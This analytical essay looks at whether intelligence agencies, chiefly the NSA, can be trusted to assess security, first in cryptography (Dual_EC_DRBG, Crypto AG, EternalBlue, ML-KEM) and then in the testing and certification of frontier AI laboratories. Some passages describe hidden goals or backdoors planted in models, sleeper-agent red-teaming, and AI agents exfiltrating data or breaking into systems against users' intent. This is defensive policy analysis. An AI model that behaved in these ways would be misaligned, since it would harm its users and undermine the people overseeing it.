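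In January 2020 the NSA reported a serious flaw in Windows to Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 January and publicly credited the agency. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that Windows uses to check whether a website or program is genuine. The owner of such a certificate multiplies a standard base point by a secret number and publishes the resulting point. Windows recognised a trusted certificate by its published point but didn't check that a copy used the same base point. On the small curve used to explain Dual_EC_DRBG, suppose the base point is (5, 1) and the published point is (0, 6). A forger would normally have to discover that the secret number is 7. But a forger who declares (0, 6) to be the base point can use 1 instead, because 1 × (0, 6) is (0, 6).

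The agency did not treat every Windows flaw this way. Former officials said it had exploited another, known as EternalBlue, for more than five years. It warned Microsoft in early 2017, after somebody had stolen the code it used to exploit the flaw. The Shadow Brokers published the code that April, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers in British hospitals and many other places.

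### The rejection of Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with little computing power. It then asked ISO to include them in an international standard. By then the Snowden leaks had made Dual_EC_DRBG notorious, and some national experts at ISO wanted more than the agency's assurance that the ciphers were secure.

The designers of a cipher normally publish a rationale, which lists the attacks they tried and explains why they believe the cipher resists them. The NSA published none for Simon and Speck until 2017, and its critics at ISO found that the document mostly cited other people's research. They particularly wanted to know how the agency had chosen the number of rounds. The NSA claimed that in every version at least a quarter of the rounds were beyond the reach of known attacks. When the critics combined the agency's own figures,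 they got 12.5 to 27.8 per cent for most versions of Simon and at most 18.2 per cent for Speck. The designers replied that people had misread a deliberately cautious estimate, and they halved the estimate. The critics say the designers also refused to answer when asked whether the NSA knew of attacks that academics had not yet published.

Tech Monitor reports that delegates feared a backdoor, though nobody has publicly demonstrated one. In April 2018, after three ballots, eight of the 16 countries at a meeting in Wuhan voted to cancel the project, four to continue it, and four abstained. The committee said its decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security or quality. Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, defended them as good ciphers that the agency and outside researchers had analysed for years.

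If Ziring was right, the makers of small devices lost an efficient option because of what the NSA had done with a different standard. The loss was limited, since ISO already recognised two lightweight ciphers, one from Orange and one from Sony. The designers had also withdrawn the smallest versions, on which their efficiency claims mostly rested. But ISO still published standards for using the ciphers in radio identification tags in November 2018, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, and it confirmed the one for Simon in 2024, according to Genorma, a catalogue of standards. Rejecting the ciphers from the general standard was reasonable even if they were sound, because the NSA could have settled the doubts and chose not to.

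### The argument over a second layer

A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve methods that most internet connections use to agree on keys. In 2024 NIST standardised a replacement called ML-KEM, which relies on problems about lattices (grids of points in many dimensions). Many engineers want to use a "hybrid" of ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve method, so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA preferred ML-KEM alone for American national security systems.

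The dispute reached its height in 2025 and 2026 at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) specifies how to use ML-KEM in web encryption without a second layer. Opponents saw this as another attempt by the NSA to get weaker encryption into a standard, though they did not claim to know how to break ML-KEM. An objector in *WG Last Call*, a mailing-list discussion, thought it was probably secure but called relying on it alone "bad risk management at best". If somebody did break it, every connection that an eavesdropper had recorded would become readable at once. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, wrote that the extra layer adds 32 bytes and less than a thousandth of a second.

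Supporters answered that a single method is simpler and the elliptic-curve layer will provide no protection once quantum computers can break it. Some buyers also have to use ML-KEM alone. In the same discussion, Dukhovni (2026) defended publication on the narrower ground that people who choose ML-KEM alone need a stable description of how to use it.

After three rounds of comment, the working group's chairs declared in July 2026 that there was rough consensus to publish. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, considered the outcome defensible but criticised how the chairs had counted support. They put it at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and recognised experts, then refused to tell a European Commission official how they had reached that figure. By November the document was awaiting final editing, with a label meaning that the IETF takes no position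 on whether the method is suitable. By then the IETF had published the hybrid methods as a proper standard, in Kwiatkowski and Stebila (2026), *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*.

New research soon complicated both positions. On 30 November Anthropic, the AI company, published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the attack is far slower than existing ones at real key sizes but lowers long-term confidence in such lattices. A panel of independent cryptographers wrote CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which advised people to keep moving to the new standards. It also encouraged hybrids built on different kinds of mathematics, which helps the case for a second layer.

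Two days later the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up the move, and now allowed them to use hybrids where needed. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some existing cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the agency's list of methods to look out for included the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not the older RSA system. He inferred that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA has not confirmed this, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes a joint government statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". If Valsorda is right, the second layer in the most common hybrid adds less protection than its supporters believed, though it still does not weaken ML-KEM. He also took the NSA's change of position as a sign that it had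 opposed hybrids for simplicity's sake. That is plausible, but an agency with a worse motive could have made the same concession in an emergency.

### Why the known cases don't give a rate

A successful backdoor stays secret until somebody leaks it or an intruder finds it by chance, and Crypto AG's customers waited half a century for proof. Honest advice also tends to go unnoticed, because a repaired flaw causes no disaster. The public learned why the S-boxes were good only because academics rediscovered the attack they were designed to resist. But an agency can publicise its helpful acts when it wants credit, as the NSA did in 2020.

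Invented figures show how far this can distort the record. Suppose an agency sabotages five of the 100 products it advises on, and the public discovers half of the sabotage but only one in twenty of the honest contributions. About a third of the known cases will be sabotage. If the agency instead sabotages 20 products, and the public discovers only one of those but half of the honest contributions, the known cases will be 40 of honest help and one of sabotage, even though the agency sabotages four times as many products.

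### Does it help if the agency's own government uses the product?

George said the NSA took care over DES because the US government and American banks were going to use it, so it "had to be as good as advertised". The agency also recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. It seems natural to trust an agency more when a weakness would hurt its own side, and the cases allow a rough test of whether that is right.

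| Case | Did the US government rely on it? | Who could exploit the weakness? | What the NSA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES S-boxes | Yes | Anyone who knew the attack | Approved a design that resisted it |
| DES key length | Yes | Anyone who could afford the machine | Argued for a shorter key |
| First Secure Hash Algorithm | Yes | Anyone who found the flaw | Corrected it |
| Windows certificate flaw | Yes | Anyone who found the flaw | Reported it |
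| EternalBlue | Yes | Anyone who found the flaw | Kept it for years |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Yes, in the Defense Department | Only the holder of d | Very probably planted it |
| Crypto AG's readable machines | No | Any sufficiently skilled codebreaker | Designed the weakness |

An agency seems less likely to weaken a product that its own government relies on. The only product in the table that the NSA certainly weakened against ordinary codebreakers was one its own government did not use, and Crypto AG kept secure versions for favoured customers. But reliance offers little protection against a weakness that the agency expects only it can exploit, as with Dual_EC_DRBG. EternalBlue shows that an agency may also risk keeping quiet about a flaw that others could find, if the intelligence it provides is good enough. The best sign of honest help is that the agency's government depends on the same product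 with the same settings, and that the design leaves no room for a backdoor only the agency can use.

ML-KEM does fairly well on this test. It has no permanent constant like Q, because a hash function generates new public numbers from a random seed for each key. The NSA could still know of a mathematical attack that nobody else has found, but it would be betting American secrets that no rival finds it too. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the agency's own rules require the largest version, ML-KEM-1024, at every level of classification. The most widely available hybrid for web traffic uses the smaller ML-KEM-768, so the government's reliance on ML-KEM-1024 is less direct evidence that the version most people will use is secure.

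## What do intelligence agencies now assess at frontier AI laboratories?

The NSA tests how well AI models can hack, and it advises AI companies on security. There are proposals for signals intelligence agencies to certify that a laboratory's protections would keep a foreign state from stealing its model weights, but no public document up to December 2026 shows the NSA or any other such agency doing so.

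| Activity | Question it answers | Who does it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What could someone do with this model? | The NSA and other agencies, and a Commerce Department centre |
| Advising a laboratory | How could the laboratory protect itself better? | The NSA, with civilian agencies |
| Certifying a laboratory | Would its protections stop a particular kind of attacker? | Nobody, as far as the public record shows |

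If a test finds that a model can break into a bank's network, the model's weights become more attractive to thieves, so the laboratory's protections matter more.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a benchmark and a voluntary framework. The NSA acts for the Defense Department, and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, acts for Homeland Security.

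The benchmark is classified and measures "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that designation. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but doesn't need their agreement. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its own model scored.

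Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days end when the first outside companies receive the model, which may be well before its public release. The access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

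An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, because he didn't want to hinder America's lead over China. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), his AI adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let laboratories take part without delaying their releases.

A company can refuse to hand over a model, but the text gives it no way to contest the NSA's decision to classify that model. As Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, wrote, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label formally leads only to an invitation, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the government can put pressure on developers through contracts, research funding and export controls.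 The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models, though a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

Nothing in the order asks the NSA to inspect a laboratory's network, buildings or staff.

### The August framework and "all the models"

A White House official said in early August that the agencies had met the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). According to Semafor, the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. It told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. This leaves a gap in a scheme to find dangerous hacking tools, although it would be sensible in a scheme to prevent theft, since nobody needs to steal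 those models.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland that "we want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that access could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy on government computers, or receive it to test the security of classified networks. The difference matters to a laboratory because only a copy on government computers would normally put the weights outside its control. Kosiba did not say which arrangement he meant, which companies were involved, or whether any had handed over an unreleased model.

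The NSA judges whether AI models are dangerously good at hacking, and it also has its own uses for models that are. The New York Times, cited by Defense One, reported that the NSA was testing versions of Anthropic's Mythos model on the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, has set up a task force across the two organisations to put commercial models on their most secret networks. Most of the task force's technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI security centre, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

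### The Commerce Department's tests

Civilian officials at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) were testing models before the order. CAISI is part of NIST, which published Dual_EC_DRBG. It made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024 under a different name, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

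These agreements let CAISI test models before and after their release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would hide. Although the agreements are civilian, they also allow testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

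Spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should run the tests, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order gave the main decision to the NSA and a consulting role to NIST. Reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations emerged soon afterwards and prompted a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

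In Britain, the AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, tests models. The NCSC, the defensive part of GCHQ, publishes advice on securing them. There is no public sign that GCHQ certifies laboratories either.

### Advice to laboratories

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum that deals more directly with laboratory security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the NSA's AI security centre and several departments 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The government could share threat intelligence, help to vet staff, improve the physical and cyber security of data centres, and run joint red-team exercises, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

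Another clause required the NSA's director and the head of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, including "conformity verification" for high-security ones. This means checking that a system meets a standard, and it is the closest either document comes to certification. But the memorandum is about AI that military and intelligence bodies use. A method for checking a system on a secret government network might later be used to check a laboratory, though the memorandum does not require this.

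The government has since adopted the term "super intelligence", and the NSA's centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA's web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes a mission covering national security systems and defence contractors. The centre offers to find weaknesses, work with industry and promote good practice, but the page mentions no certificate for laboratories. The NSA also provides free cybersecurity services to any company with a Defense Department contract, so a laboratory with such a contract would qualify.

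In October 2026 the centre, CISA and the centre's counterpart at NIST published ten voluntary practices for laboratories. According to the NSA (2026), they cover incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that their users did not intend, such as moving data out or breaking into other systems. The threat in these incidents is the laboratory's own model, but some of the advice would also hinder a foreign thief. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices include restricting agents' network access to an approved list and watching any channel through which someone could copy the weights.

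The guidance recommends that "independent external auditors" check these controls, and does not offer the NSA's own services. But it does ask laboratories to report incidents and near misses to the NSA and NIST centres. These reports would help the agencies warn other companies, and would also give the NSA a record of where each laboratory's controls had failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised a related concern that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems under the June order could make those systems a target.

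The agency and the laboratories had closer dealings by December. American agencies worked with the AI companies to assess the companies' cryptographic discoveries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). CBS News noted that thieves might steal any code-breaking methods the laboratories find. Besides its weights, a laboratory may therefore hold secrets that directly interest signals intelligence agencies, including its own government's.

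### What protection against a state would mean

The usual measure of laboratory security is the set of five levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker.

| Level | Attack it should withstand | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
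| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, and disloyal employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

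SL4 is the first level meant to protect against states. The states with the strongest hackers can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, so a leading laboratory should expect such a state to consider it worth attacking. SL5 is for the handful of targets that such a state wants most. Attackers at that level may be years ahead of public knowledge, and they can use infrastructure that their government has built up over decades.

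RAND describes its top level, SL5, cautiously. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most" of the operations in its class, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. Even an honest SL5 certificate would therefore not rule out a successful theft.

Attacks can also go well beyond hacking. A follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 methods. An attacker might bribe or blackmail an employee, get an agent hired, tamper with equipment before delivery, or pick up the faint signals that computers give off. An assessor certifying a laboratory against all of these would have to examine its recruitment, suppliers and buildings as well as its software.

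Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also apply the five levels to a laboratory's research ideas, which are harder to guard than weights because they exist in conversations and people's heads. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas, so a certificate would mean little unless it specified both the level and what was protected. They also caution that their lists of measures are estimated minimums and not a complete standard, which someone would have to write before an agency could certify a laboratory.

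### Why anyone wants an intelligence agency to do it

An SL4 or SL5 attacker is a state, and signals intelligence agencies carry out this kind of attack themselves. They know which methods work, and by spying on foreign services they may learn which ones those services use. A private security company can hire talented hackers, but it can't lawfully intercept a country's communications or spend $1 billion imitating an enemy. Some defences also depend on governments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the highest levels of protection for research ideas might be impossible to reach without government help, because they involve shielded rooms and staff vetted to government standards.

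*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) supports its case with Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 exercise in which an NSA team attacked American military networks and simulated attacks on critical infrastructure. The exercise exposed weak defences across the government and helped lead to the creation of Cyber Command. This is good evidence that an attack by an official team can get institutions to act. It is weaker evidence that the attackers need an intelligence agency's secrets, because the team used only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment. A private team with permission might have found the same weaknesses, but officials might have ignored its findings.

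### Proposals for attacking and certifying laboratories

Banerjee and Aarne put forward the most detailed plan. Their main worry is that an attacker could secretly alter a model so that it serves someone else, for example by writing insecure code for certain customers. An intruder usually has to get into the laboratory's systems first, as a thief would, although poisoned text on the public internet can sometimes do the job from outside. They would split the exercise accordingly:

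1. Teams from the intelligence agencies try to reach the laboratory's training data, computer clusters and development systems.
2. Private companies that specialise in AI security assume that an intruder has got in, and try to corrupt a model. They work on copies, because damaging a real training run could waste millions of dollars.

The private teams would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose these advantages round by round, to show how much protection a laboratory needs before its defenders start catching the attacks. One or two volunteer laboratories would take part in the first year, and two or three more would join in the second. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for laboratories that have large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure.

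The government would classify the results to avoid guiding real attackers, and share anonymized lessons with participating companies. This is government red-teaming but not certification, because customers would learn nothing about how a particular laboratory had done. Banerjee and Aarne separately want NIST to write voluntary security standards based on RAND's levels. If an agency's team tested a laboratory against those standards and published a verdict, that would be certification, but they don't propose it.

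Other proposals cover parts of the problem:

- Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to bring American AI systems up to SL5. Nevo led RAND's original study.
- IFP's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a $250 million pilot that would include red-team tests at leading laboratories. The testers would look for ways to plant hidden behaviour in a model through its training.
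- A Senate bill of July 2026, published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), is about testing models before their release. It lists model theft among the attacks that can exploit a weakness in an AI system, which gives testers a reason to think about security as well as capability.

On RAND's scale, a standard state operation takes about a year and a top-priority one takes several. A test that fit within the June framework's 30 days could find obvious weaknesses, but it could hardly imitate either kind of operation.

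### The argument over secrecy

The executive order classifies the benchmark without giving a reason. One likely reason is that publishing it would show adversaries which hacking techniques the government can and can't detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges this but thinks the secrecy goes much too far. The order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives Congress's auditors no role. She adds that nobody could get the criteria or the results through freedom of information requests. When governments approve drugs or check the safety of cars, they publish at least some of their criteria, and courts and outside experts can later review the records.

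A Semafor columnist was less troubled, arguing that the government has little to hide yet because companies know far more about AI safety than it does and nobody can really certify a model as safe. He thought the scheme mainly gave officials early notice of new capabilities for attack and defence, which they would want to keep private anyway. That is a reasonable case for an early-warning system, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rely on the result, because a warning is useful to the government even if nobody else sees it.

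The case for secrecy is also stronger for some parts of the scheme than for others. Test questions lose their value once developers can train a model on them, and a list of undetected attacks would be dangerous if an adversary obtained it. It is harder to see what an adversary would gain from the rules for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that NIST publish criteria for those partners. It also objects that the NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

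It proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors, while government agencies make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model gets the label. But they already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so they would be much more independent of the laboratories than of the NSA.

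Hickok expects that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. She was writing about models, but a certificate of laboratory security would meet the same resistance if the evidence behind it stayed secret. A foreign ministry deciding whether to send its data to an American laboratory would have to rely on the agency's word.

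## How far do the precedents apply to certifying AI laboratory security?

Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG give good reason to distrust an agency that recommends a security component, but weaker reason to distrust one that inspects an American laboratory to protect American model weights. They are more relevant to the laboratory's foreign customers than to the laboratory itself.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) comes close to making the comparison. It discusses a proposed security processor, built into AI chips, that would let countries prove to each other how they had used the chips. Aarne and Petrie worry that the processor's designers could hide a weakness in it, and they cite the suspicions about the NSA's role in DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think a hidden weakness might be even harder to spot in a chip's physical defences,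 because designing those is a less established science than cryptography. DES is a poor example of a hidden weakness, since the NSA approved tables that made the cipher stronger and anyone could see that the key was short. Aarne and Petrie would check chip-factory staff for links to intelligence agencies, but they also expect those agencies to help catch cheats.

Other writers welcome the agencies' help. Lawfare said it made sense for them to help test models because of their deep expertise in cybersecurity and AI. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) recommends that NSA and CISA teams test laboratories' defences by attacking them. It lists reasons a laboratory might refuse: its intellectual property, its duties to protect personal data, disruption to its work, and the fear that exposed flaws would bring more government scrutiny.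 The list omits the possibility that an agency might keep a flaw secret for its own use.

### The argument from precedent

The case against having an intelligence agency certify AI laboratory security rests mainly on that possibility. The version of the argument below is a reconstruction, not any one critic's wording.

1. A signals intelligence agency gains from being able to get into systems that other people believe are secure.
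2. Agencies have acted on this by weakening products they vouched for.
3. The people who relied on those products could not tell.
4. An agency that certified an AI laboratory would have the same motive and a similar opportunity.
5. So nobody should rely on its certificate.

The first premise is true, and may be truer now than when the NSA was designing ciphers for Crypto AG. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) reports that fibre-optic cables and better foreign encryption had made interception much harder by the end of the 1990s. The agency then made breaking into networks its priority. Inspecting a laboratory would reveal the kind of flaw needed to break into its network. But the premise leaves out what an agency loses when a rival uses the same flaw, and that loss varies greatly between systems.

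The evidence for the second premise is conclusive in Crypto AG's case and strong in Dual_EC_DRBG's, though people still argue about the latter. In the podcast episode *Dual_EC_DRBG with Justin Schuh and Matthew Green* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2024), the two guests debated whether the NSA had planted a backdoor or just blundered badly. One proven case is enough to show that agencies sometimes do this, but even two would not show how often. The NSA has also strengthened products it vouched for.

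The third premise is only half right. Several of Crypto AG's customers found real weaknesses in their machines, and two Microsoft researchers publicly described the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG fourteen months after NIST published it. But none of them could establish who had caused the weakness or whether anybody was using it. Withholding would be even harder to prove. If an agency passes a laboratory and another tester later finds a serious flaw there, the agency can say that it missed the flaw, as honest assessors sometimes do.

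The fourth premise is the weakest, because certification could do harm in several ways and the opportunity differs for each. The conclusion would not follow even if all four premises were true, because an assessor that hides some of its findings may still report enough to make its certificate worth having.

### Four ways certification could do harm

| Possible harm | Closest case | How well it fits |
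|---|---|---|
| The agency finds a flaw and leaves it out of its report | EternalBlue, the Windows flaw that the NSA kept for years | Partly, because the NSA was not assessing Windows for anyone |
| The agency recommends a component that it can penetrate | Dual_EC_DRBG and Crypto AG's readable ciphers | Closely |
| The agency uses its access to collect user data or copy weights | None | Neither case is a direct precedent |
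| A pass discourages other people from testing | The certification of Juniper's ScreenOS | Closely, although no intelligence agency carried it out |

Neither the Crypto AG affair nor the Dual_EC_DRBG affair involved an agency that inspected someone else's finished system, found a weakness and certified the system anyway. At Crypto AG, the NSA had designed the weaknesses itself, so it did not need to look for them. Swiss foreign intelligence is a closer parallel because it withheld what it knew about the company from the police, but the police had asked it for information, not for an assessment of the machines.

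An agency might also say too little about a flaw without meaning to exploit it. Kostyuk and Landau recall a worry from NIST's open competition to replace DES. If the NSA had warned NIST of a classified weakness in one of the candidates, NIST could not have told the public why it was dropping that cipher. The problem never arose, but it could easily arise at a laboratory. If an agency team broke in with a secret technique, it might be able to tell engineers without security clearances which server was at risk but not how the team got in, so the engineers would have to guess at the repair.

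The harm with the best historical support is that an agency recommends a penetrable component. The NSA has done this openly. In 1993 the public learned of Clipper, an encryption chip with a secret algorithm designed by the NSA, for which the government would hold copies of the keys. When NIST proposed to make the system a standard, only two of the 320 comments it received were favourable, but it approved the standard anyway. Unlike the users of Dual_EC_DRBG, Clipper's critics knew that the system was penetrable.

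The same harm could reach an AI laboratory through advice. Mitch and colleagues want researchers to develop tamper-resistant hardware modules that can protect the weights of the largest models, and they suggest that government agencies with a need for secure computing could build prototypes. That is sensible, since no such module yet works at that scale, but the modules protecting the weights might then contain an agency's engineering. If the agency also assessed laboratories and was quicker to approve the module it knew, laboratories would have a strong reason to buy it. Companies had a similar reason to keep the NSA's P and Q when the official tests covered no other points. Mitch and colleagues do not raise this risk, which is an inference from the history of Dual_EC_DRBG. It arises when one agency both helps develop the module and assesses laboratories, so an agency that only inspects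 what a laboratory has chosen for itself does not create it.

We can learn little from either precedent about the abuse of access. Crypto AG's owners and the holder of a trapdoor could read messages without entering a customer's premises. The closest parallel is the visits that Crypto AG's staff made to worried customers, who sometimes showed the staff how they had broken a machine. An agency team that succeeded in a test attack on a laboratory would get much further, reaching the weights or users' conversations with the models. A more realistic test would bring the team closer to both.

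The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams of auditors to find it. Teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. The experiment tested a model rather than a laboratory's defences, but checking either thoroughly requires deep access.

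The think tank's main concern is that somebody with that access could also change a model's behaviour. It argues that the executive branch, including the NSA, has good reason to look for hidden loyalties to an AI company or a foreign state, but none to look for loyalties to itself. NOBUS reasoning leads to the same pattern in network security, where an agency closes the holes that rivals could use and keeps those it believes only it can use. This parallel is an inference, since the think tank was writing about models, not networks.

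An American agency has a less obvious reason to copy an American laboratory's weights, because the government can negotiate for a copy on its own computers. But the company or another part of the government can interrupt access that depends on an agreement. According to Defense One, parts of the NSA temporarily lost the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute between the company and the administration over export controls. A stolen copy would avoid such interruptions, though there is no public evidence that the NSA has considered taking one.

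False assurance doesn't require dishonesty. Checkoway and colleagues point out that Juniper had followed the accepted practice of the time. An accredited laboratory still approved its product, even though the product's main safeguard never ran. The danger therefore exists whoever the certifier is. Crypto AG similarly benefited from the Swiss police's letter about their inconclusive inquiry. Organizations can also pass false assurance along, as RSA did when it relied on NIST, which had relied on the NSA.

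At an AI laboratory, the damage would come after certification, if staff stopped looking for flaws and customers stopped asking about them. Mitch and colleagues warn that government-led schemes can produce a "checklist mentality", in which companies do the minimum the rules require. An intelligence agency's reputation could make this worse, because a laboratory's directors might see little point in paying a private company for a second assessment after the NSA's.

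### Why an American laboratory is different

Crypto AG sold compromised cipher machines to foreign governments whose messages the Americans wanted to read, whereas the American government wants to protect American model weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that stolen models could strengthen China's armed forces and economy, and that companies cannot protect them alone. An agency that certified a laboratory while concealing a known vulnerability would be risking something its own government values.

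The risk of keeping quiet about a flaw depends on how easily others could find and exploit it. If an administrator has reused a weak password, any competent intruder may discover it, and keeping quiet would be reckless. But the agency may conclude, by NOBUS ("nobody but us") reasoning, that no rival can use a flaw if exploiting it takes a building full of supercomputers or access to cables that only one or two states can tap.

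On RAND's five-level scale, a flaw that only the most capable states can exploit matters mainly at the top level, SL5. The agency's interest in protecting American weights therefore makes its assurances more credible at the lower levels, where private testers can also do much of the evaluation, than at SL5, where laboratories most need an intelligence agency's knowledge. This conclusion combines RAND's levels with NOBUS reasoning and does not appear in the sources discussed.

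People outside the agency can also check a laboratory much more easily than they could check a cipher machine. A foreign ministry could examine the machine it had bought, but not the company's design files or the variants that other countries received. A laboratory controls its own systems, can read its own records of who did what, and can hire as many testers as it likes. Mitch and colleagues note that many laboratories already use internal or outside attack teams. They also suggest starting with "purple team" exercises, in which government attackers work openly alongside the laboratory's defenders. The defenders would see each technique as the attackers used it, but an agency could still notice a second way in, keep it secret, and try it later.

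Private tests are an imperfect check on the agency, because government teams can do things that private ones usually can't. Some use classified intelligence to imitate particular foreign states. Government tests can also last longer. Mitch and colleagues cite a CISA team that spent eight months testing a single federal agency, while the commercial engagements they looked at typically lasted two or three months. A private team's failure to find anything is therefore only modest evidence that the government team had nothing to hide.

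Another difference is that an assessor can only withhold flaws that other people have left, and the laboratory may close one by accident the next time it updates its software. The NSA chose the weaknesses in Crypto AG's ciphers, so it knew exactly where they were and could expect some of them to last for decades. Somebody who holds the trapdoor for a published constant is in a similar position. A withheld flaw is therefore usually less durable than a planted one, which gives an agency less reason to risk its reputation for it.

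The agency that tests a laboratory doesn't have to be the one that certifies it. Mitch and colleagues set out three schemes for enforcing security standards at laboratories, one run by a new institute in the Commerce Department, one by a federal purchasing programme, and one by an industry consortium. They want the NSA to help with testing, but it would not issue the certificate in any of the three. Its testers could still withhold a flaw, but somebody else would decide whether their evidence was good enough.

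### Replies to these differences

AI laboratories also hold the conversations of foreign users, and an agency's wish to protect the weights doesn't extend to those. A laboratory may store the two in separate systems, and a flaw in one need not expose the other. An agency could then sincerely help the laboratory protect its weights while saying nothing about a way to read what a foreign ministry typed into a chatbot. A certificate that covered only the weights would still be accurate. Crypto AG similarly sold secure machines to some customers and, under the same name, machines whose messages could be read to others. The parallel is an inference, and there is no evidence that any agency has treated a laboratory this way.

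Being an ally is not much protection against American spying. The Americans used Crypto AG to spy on NATO members, and at first the NSA would not tell the BND, which co-owned the company, how to break one of the machines. A friendly government may reasonably believe that the United States would not want its secrets to reach Beijing, but it has less reason to believe that the United States does not want to read them.

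Juniper was an American company and the federal government used its firewalls, but neither fact protected its customers. Kostyuk and Landau describe what happened as "the worst that could happen", because a hostile state took over a backdoor that an American agency had developed. That goes a little further than the evidence, since nobody has shown that anyone knew d for Juniper's original Q. Even without that proof, if Bloomberg's sources are right about the Defense Department's part, the department's interest in the safety of American systems did not prevent it from making them easier to attack, whether or not it understood the risk.

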